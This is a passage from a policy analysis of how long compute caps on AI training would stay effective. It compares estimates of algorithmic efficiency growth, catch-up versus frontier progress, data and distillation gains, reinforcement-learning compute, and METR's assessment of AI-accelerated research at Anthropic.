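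Ho's 2024 equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Yet some companies clearly have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal. If "nine times slower" means that the halving time is nine times longer, an annual factor of 3 becomes about 1.13, and a tenfold margin lasts 19 years instead of two. That is an extreme case, not a best estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates an annual factor of about 3, with an interval of 2 to 40.

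Most of these equations also assume the same efficiency gain at every scale of training, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict. Ho calculates that their results imply efficiency gains of about 2.2 times per year at 10^23 FLOP, though this requires extrapolating from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP.

There is too little public data on post-training compute to fit a trend. Ho lists a roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but this was a one-time gain, not a yearly rate. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning.

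Even so, Ho believes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. Estimates from different approaches all point to rapid progress, and he doubts that this is a coincidence, although he grants that the approaches share many of the same weaknesses. He also compares two OpenAI models trained with similar compute, GPT-3 and the more recent gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the size of the improvement implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. His best guess for all training compute, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says that this judgement might change from one day to the next.

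Agreement between published figures can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar rates that measure different things: Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for pretraining halves every 8 months (about 2.8x a year), a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study that found the price of running models falling about 3x a year. An older collection, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found mostly 2.5x to 3.5x a year at fixed performance, but its compiler's best guess was about 6.3x.

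### Estimates from the second half of 2026

More recent work has mostly reused the same numbers. In August, Barnett cited a range of 3 to 60 without choosing a value within it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September, criticises the standard equation, arguing that past progress strongly favoured large training runs, but it doesn't give drafters a new rate.

The most recent central estimate, from October, is that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached it by combining four earlier estimates. Half the weight goes to the study of inference prices, which found that the computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is divided equally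 among three estimates of training efficiency: the 8-month halving for language models, a 9-month halving for image recognition, and the part of the gains measured by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale, which is a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

This combination suits Tadepalli's question of whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on how much work a chip can do when it runs a model. More efficient inference doesn't affect a cap on training compute in the same way, so half of his figure measures something else. Without the inference study, the three training estimates average just under 2 a year. But none of their data extend past 2023, and the lowest estimate excludes by design the gains that grow with scale. Tadepalli's estimate is therefore weak evidence against Scher's higher one, despite being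 newer.

His sensitivity analysis may be more useful to someone drafting a compute cap. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than all his other inputs combined. Anyone choosing a cap faces the same gap in the evidence.

### Which rate matters for a cap

Separating catch-up progress from frontier progress resolves much of the disagreement. Catch-up progress, which Scher measured, is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the efficiency gained by the most capable models at the scale where developers train them. It is measured by how much more compute developers would have needed to reach the new level of capability with the old methods.

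Catch-up is probably faster for two reasons. A developer trying to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation, or use it to produce training data. The developer also knows that the goal is achievable, and perhaps roughly how. Neither advantage exists for a capability that no model has yet. Ho writes in his newsletter for Epoch AI that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but can't produce higher ones with 10^25 FLOP.

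A cap set below today's frontier therefore weakens at the catch-up rate at first. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used almost four times MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. If compute requirements fell as fast as Scher or Shah forecast, an equally capable model would have fitted under that limit within five to seven months. But developers at the cap eventually match the strongest model trained before the cap took effect. After that they have no better model to learn from, and further gains come at the frontier rate.

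This changes the lifetime formula. Let L be the compute used for the strongest existing model, with C and R as before the cap and the compute that the dangerous capability needs. If L lies between C and R, then approximately

t = ln(L / C) / ln(catch-up factor) + ln(R / L) / ln(frontier factor)

In the earlier example, the largest run used 10^26 FLOP and the dangerous capability needs 10^27. With a catch-up factor of 20 and a frontier factor of 6, a cap at 10^26 lasts about 15 months. A cap at 10^24 lasts about 34 months, including 18 months of catch-up. At a uniform factor of 6, the lower cap would have lasted 46 months. A cap far below the frontier therefore lasts longer, but by less than it would if efficiency always improved at the frontier rate. The formula assumes that developers can use the strongest existing models as teachers. If the owners of those models withheld them, catch-up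 would take longer.

If the cap is set at today's frontier, the first term is zero and only frontier progress counts. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that with training compute held constant, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent pace of 0.55. At 0.3 units a year, another improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years. The paper's range for the rate is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the same improvement could take between two and ten years.

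A cap above the frontier prevents nothing until training runs grow to reach it. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, runs would take about 17 months to reach a cap ten times larger than today's largest run. During that time developers gain from both larger runs and better methods, and the margin shrinks at the frontier rate. Catch-up still matters because it determines how soon less wealthy developers can match the leaders. It also matters under any cap that some developers exceed, whether with permission or in secret. Other developers can use their models as teachers, so catch-up continues for as long as the developers above the cap stay ahead.

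Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up, which requires only release dates, scores and compute figures for real models. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a very large model with old methods, which is expensive and has little commercial purpose, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models. The sixfold figure is the most relevant estimate for a cap at the frontier, but it is subject to all the problems of estimating k. For a cap well below the frontier, the evidence supports a factor of 10 to 20 more strongly than the commonly quoted factor of 3.

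The table below gives each estimate as an annual efficiency factor. The intervals are not directly comparable because some are statistical and others reflect the spread between methods or personal judgement.

| Source | Method | Period of data | Annual factor | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Cheapest network that matches AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 1.6 with shorter AlexNet training | Training compute for image recognition |
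| Ho and colleagues | Fitted equation for prediction error | 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (90%) | Pretraining compute for language models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scale, with k from Llama models | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 | Frontier progress |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison within capability bands | 2023–2025 | 10 (median) | 2–400 | Catch-up progress |
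| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | 20 | 7–40 (95%) | Compute for a given capability, all models |
| MIRI (Scher) | Lines through the cheapest models at each score | 2023–2025 | 16 (median), 60 (weighted mean) | Overall guess 20, 2–200 (80%) | Catch-up progress |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Judgement from all the estimates | Studies up to early 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | All training compute, post-training included |
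| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2012–2025 | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | Half inference, half training efficiency |

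## What the gains consist of, and whether small training runs share them

Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen tenfold each year. At that rate, training became about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms aren't that different. His explanations are that much of the gain may come from better training data, and that some methods save more compute in larger runs, so developers kept gaining from the same few inventions as they scaled up. A cap stops runs from growing but does little to stop developers from improving their data.

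### Architecture and training recipes

A model's architecture determines how much arithmetic it does for each token. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In the formula for training compute, 6 × N × D, N then counts only the parameters that each token uses. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses a tenth of them per token takes about as much compute to train on a given text as a dense model with 60 billion, and usually performs better.

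DeepSeek-V3 has this design. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that its final training run took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1-405B took almost 31 million hours on the more powerful H100. He credits mixture of experts, a new form of attention (which relates the words in a text to one another) and arithmetic with fewer digits. Using fewer digits makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so that part of the saving wouldn't help a developer under a cap counted in FLOP.

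Other gains come from the training recipe, such as a better optimiser. The optimiser is the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters, and a better one achieves more with each adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues measured several such improvements on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a small version of the architecture that underlies today's leading language models. They changed one component at a time and recorded how much compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

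| Change to the recipe | Factor by which it cut compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A modern optimiser (AdamW) instead of an older one (SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding the order of words | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

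These gains don't multiply. Judging by their separate effects, four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but they cut it by a factor of only 1.33. The researchers suspect that an old component works worse in a modern design than it did in its own time. Testing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

These savings hardly changed with scale in the experiments, so even a low cap wouldn't block them. They are also modest, totaling less than tenfold by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Josephson's team found a 3.5-fold saving from three techniques combined on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues say one of those techniques, FlashAttention, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

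### Better data and stronger teachers

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress", meaning all the gains that compute doesn't explain, comes from better data. Ho finds this partly convincing. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now use heavily filtered, often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay a great deal for it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

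In September 2026 Patel and Han tested the idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public text collection. They trained combinations of these from scratch with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text collection to the newest cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would make a model better.

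Together, the newest recipe and data cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, well below the standard estimate of 3. That is about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show some of the gains. They also left out synthetic data, text written by experts and other new sources. Most of their datasets were different selections from the same web scrape, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains.

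Filtering training text probably helps small runs most. A small model has little capacity, so poor text hurts it a lot, while a large model can absorb almost anything useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. So better filtering would still help under a low compute cap, and might help more there than at the frontier. But the experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP. The lowest proposed ban is a hundred thousand times higher, at 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with that much compute may already be large enough to gain little from filtering.

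Models can also write training data for other models. For phi-4, Microsoft used OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o to produce much of the text. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team estimated in a 2025 article that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget, an unusually large share. The EU AI Act counts this computation but President Biden's executive order didn't, so the same model could have had a different total under each.

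DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Producing DistilBERT also took compute to train the teacher and generate its outputs, but compute rules typically count only the student's own training, according to researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind. Distillation is common because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its two smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

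A low cap on new training runs would still allow distillation from existing models and would leave most of the compute involved uncounted. Adding the teacher's compute to each student's total would close that gap, but one teacher can have many students, so a rule would have to count all of that compute for each student or divide it among them. But distillation stops helping once students match the strongest existing teacher. It may also explain less of the measured progress than these figures suggest. Ho notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

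### Gains that grow with the size of the run

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers in which mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the saving grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP and 3.1 at 10^24. Someone drafting a compute limit who took the fourfold saving from a frontier model would conclude that the method had cut a tenfold safety margin to 2.5. For developers held to 10^24 FLOP, the remaining margin would be about 3.2.

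A method can help only at large scale because it solves a problem that small models don't have. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on models that fitted in memory anyway, so its value became clear only when models grew. He also reports that the largest gains in the history of language models came from methods that need a lot of compute to show any benefit, above all the Transformer.

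Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect for the Transformer. They compared it with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one token after another. They trained families of both, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, on the same collection of web text, and tuned the size of the adjustments separately for each. Then they fitted a curve of the form

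error above the minimum = A × C^α

where C is training compute and the minimum is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. A Transformer without the post-2017 improvements came out at −0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The newer recipes shifted the curve, but the change of architecture made it steeper.

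The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The two exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its training compute.

The balance between model size and data also matters more at large scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. Two years later a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two recipes perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team tested but differently at larger ones.

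At about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 to the better balance and 2.6 to everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, whose value grows with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only a factor of about 20.

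Using an earlier version of the paper with higher totals, Forethought calculated how much a developer limited to small training runs would have gained. Between 2017 and 2025, developers who kept enlarging their runs gained 21,400-fold, while a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have gained only 155-fold. That is about 1.9-fold a year instead of about 3.3-fold, and nearly all of the smaller gain still comes from the switch to Transformers.

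The split depends heavily on extrapolation. The researchers ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and their largest runs used four orders of magnitude less compute than the 2023 budgets. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves fixed to the measured error at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain each time. The researchers may have understated the effect of scale, because they treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger savings, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other, and in both the saving kept growing with compute.

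Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would be more effective than earlier estimates implied. This is probably true, but the effect is smaller than the contrast between 21,400 and 155 suggests, because the small runs in these experiments used far less compute than any proposed cap would allow. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than the 10^18 in Forethought's comparison, and about 80 times larger than the 2023 budgets. A developer at that limit already has most of the Transformer's advantage. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Josephson classes its most important methods as working best at scale.

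A cap of 10^24 FLOP would block the additional gain that the same methods give in larger runs. If the exponents held up to 10^26 FLOP, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be about six times larger there than at 10^24. The cap would also block methods that begin to help only above it, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

The cap would also end efficiency gains that come only from training larger versions of the same design. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in size, each trained on more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to dense Transformers if those always need twice as much compute, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. A measured annual factor therefore depends on the old method chosen for comparison, and a factor measured against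 a very old one partly reflects growth in compute.

Companies probably avoid most of this distortion. Davidson guesses that they compare each new model with the methods of the previous one. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. To measure the gain at constant compute, it would train a model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain would be 2.5.

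Davidson considers whether AI that automates AI research could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, and he expects the correction to be small in that case. For a cap at the frontier, a tenfold margin would last 30 months by his estimates, rather than 23. He asks companies to publish data that would replace his guesses.

A company's own efficiency figure would need a larger correction for a cap far below the frontier, because the company measures at a much larger scale. The catch-up estimates need a smaller one, since they compare real models that reached the same score with less and less compute. MIRI's comparison includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that took less compute to train than the proposed limit, so whatever made it efficient works at that scale. Scale dependence is therefore a weak reason to expect a low cap to last longer than the catch-up estimates imply. It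 does justify distrusting rates that come from comparing frontier models with much older designs.

### Why a single total of FLOP can mislead

Reasoning models go through an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which typically rewards them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The article by writers at Epoch AI and DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its high-effort setting. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, though this is an informed guess because OpenAI hasn't published the compute. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning training, because o1 also uses more inference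 compute on each answer.

Suppose one developer pretrains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while another pretrains with 10^25 and spends 10^24 on reasoning training. Both report the same total, but the model with reasoning training would be much better at mathematics and science. By the Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate of what compute alone contributes, the first developer's extra 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would add only about 0.016 units of capability, or less than two weeks of recent frontier progress. The total doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every FLOP equally. Raising or lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, since the right number depends on how the developer divides its compute.

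A summed total of compute also misses some sources of a model's ability. According to the article, existing rules don't count the compute used for the separate reward models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. After release, tools such as web search and code execution add further ability without any training compute.

Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of compute. Heim and Koessler's 14% maximum for fine-tuning no longer holds, because DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used about a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute for reinforcement learning. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during that stage. The 2025 article estimated that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth at that rate has to slow once reinforcement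 learning uses most of a developer's budget, and at least one company has reached that point. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, the coding-tool maker Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model.

Cursor may not be typical, because it didn't pretrain its next model from scratch. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes further pretraining on code-heavy text, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, names the starting point as Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download. A company that starts from another developer's model naturally spends most of its own compute on the later stages. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several leading developers, told Kantrowitz (2026),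 in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that its work is now mostly for reinforcement learning, but one supplier's mix of projects is weak evidence about FLOP. There is also indirect evidence from OpenAI, whose pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so most of its progress in those years must have come from later training. These sources don't show what share of compute the leading companies now spend on later training.

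Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. Rush reports that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that it works poorly below some scale, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before a reward can reinforce the solution. Several studies also found that small models stop improving sooner. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with FLOP. If Forethought is right, a low cap would limit reasoning training indirectly, by limiting the base model. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP is probably too high to prevent it altogether, because Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a reasoning model.

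A low cap can limit this stage directly if it covers post-training. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1-Zero's post-training, at a fifth of that, took about 6 × 10^23. That is six times the 10^23 that MIRI's draft treaty allows for post-training an existing model, so the treaty would have forbidden it. A rule that counted only pretraining would not have applied to it.

Researchers disagree about whether such gains will continue to need little compute. Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, and in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that much of the recent improvement comes from models using more compute on each answer. If he is right, further gains from reasoning training would soon use up a large part of any FLOP limit, and a cap on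 total training compute would be more restrictive than the o1 example suggests. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1.

The type of training also affects how inspectors estimate compute from chip-hours. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating answers. An inspector who applied the pretraining rate to a reinforcement learning run would overstate its FLOP by a factor of about two, which would make a cap stricter than its stated limit.

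Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task with more inference, adding inference is often cheaper than doing more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference. A training cap doesn't limit inference, so it has little effect on a dangerous task that existing models can already do slowly and at great expense, particularly as the cost of a given capability falls quickly. It has more effect on tasks that today's models can't do at all.

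## Whether the rate would hold under a cap and with AI doing research

All the estimates of the annual efficiency factor come from years when the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year and people did almost all of the research. A cap would stop that growth, which might slow the discovery of better methods, but AI companies have begun to use their own models to build the next ones, which might speed it up. Either change could make the past rate a poor guide to how long a cap would remain effective.

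### The compute behind 36 innovations

If researchers could find better methods only through enormous experiments, a cap would slow the progress that weakens it. Peter Barnett of MIRI tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including variants trained only to test single components. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

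Many of the innovations took very little computation by current standards. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight of the newer H100 chips, running at their rated speed, could do the same arithmetic in less than an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, in several cases because they do the same calculation faster, which a short test can confirm. Some of these nine still require many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

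Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year, while its performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then found that a strict limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. He thinks even this overstates the effect, because researchers could have used their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That could change if the trends continue, since by 2028 the median innovation that takes significant compute would need about 10^24 FLOP.

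The published papers understate how much compute the research used because they leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. The list also excludes post-training and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, researchers who were short of compute would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models, which are the methods a cap makes valuable. A more basic problem is that the count gives every innovation the same weight, whether it saves a few percent of the compute or nine-tenths of it, so even if half of the innovations were still possible under a cap, they might not provide half of the gains.

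### Where the largest gains came from

Josephson and his team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, looked at the size of the gains instead. They called an advance compute-independent if it already helps small models, and compute-dependent if it helps only at large scale and does little for small models or even harms them. They classified advances by tracing which techniques appeared in small and large members of well-documented model families, and they tested a few on their reduced version of GPT-2. The compute-dependent advances can reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, compared with 3.5 for the three compute-independent ones they combined. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances and concludes that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

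This seems to contradict Barnett, but the Transformer appears in both studies. It is XLab's main example of an advance whose benefits come at large scale, and nearly all the other compute-dependent advances XLab found derive from it. Yet its inventors' experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. Getting the Transformer's full benefit took far more compute than inventing it.

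The remaining disagreement is about validation, which means showing that a promising method still helps in a large model. Davidson disputes XLab's conclusion, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed although fewer runs are truly at the frontier. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, since they detected the Transformer's growing advantage in three days on eight older chips, but the researchers already knew which advantage to look for. Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies now call small run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can use, and that this is probably enough to identify compute-dependent advances without constant frontier runs.

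His reply is plausible, but it doesn't help the case for a cap much. A hundred H100s running for a month at their rated speed perform about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of MIRI's proposed limit for a single run. The mid-sized experiments that Josephson considers sufficient would therefore fit under the cap.

The two researchers also differ on American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Barnett expects them to have little effect on the rate of algorithmic progress, because rival states already have enough hardware for this kind of research. Josephson expects them to delay the major breakthroughs without stopping smaller ones.

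### What a cap on single runs leaves free

Barnett's hypothetical limits are much stricter than the caps in current proposals. They restrict either the total operations a researcher or company may perform in a given period or the total hardware they may own. One example is a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, which a single H100 would use up in about 12 days. To enforce such a rule, governments would need chips that count their own operations, or central control over cloud computing.

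A cap on the size of a single training run doesn't limit a company's total compute. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company with enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP could instead do a hundred runs at the cap, or ten thousand at 10^22 FLOP. Chips reserved for its next frontier model would become available for experiments. If algorithmic progress depends on research compute, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes, such a cap could even speed up the discovery of methods that work below it.

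XLab's finding also matters less under a cap than without one. Some methods that help only above the limit would remain undiscovered, but nobody could lawfully use them. Developers held to 10^24 FLOP need methods that work at that scale, and they are allowed to test those at full size.

MIRI's draft treaty would obstruct research more than its cap alone would. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse many of the experiments that validate new ideas. Barnett himself says compute caps probably need support from other measures, such as laws, and some proposals would restrict the research directly. Without such measures, drafters have little reason to expect that a cap on single runs would lower the annual efficiency factor.

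### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on how AI affects the pace of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and the company's spending on its own AI agents, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

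METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against the interviews and internal records, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

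METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most important finding for a cap, because a cap controls only compute. METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it considers this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR believes AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but may soon.

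METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People put little effort into answering these polls, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

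Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His argument has some merit, since a published method soon helps everyone who trains below a cap. But if such details stay secret, a regulator would need confidential access to learn how quickly its cap was weakening.

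### How firm the doubling is

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR uses models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny reports. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Much of the evidence also comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz finds the doubling credible but accepts in his newsletter, thezvi, that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

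That jump came with Mythos, a model family larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as before. The distinction matters for a cap because a jump uses up part of the safety margin only once, whereas a steeper trend keeps using it up faster than before. If the jump came from Mythos's size, a cap could have prevented it.

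Epoch AI explains an earlier acceleration differently. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines best described progress since 2023, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. A new type of training could therefore have raised the pace without AI doing any of the research. METR lists reasons it might be overestimating the later acceleration, including non-AI causes, the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, and the possibility that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently.

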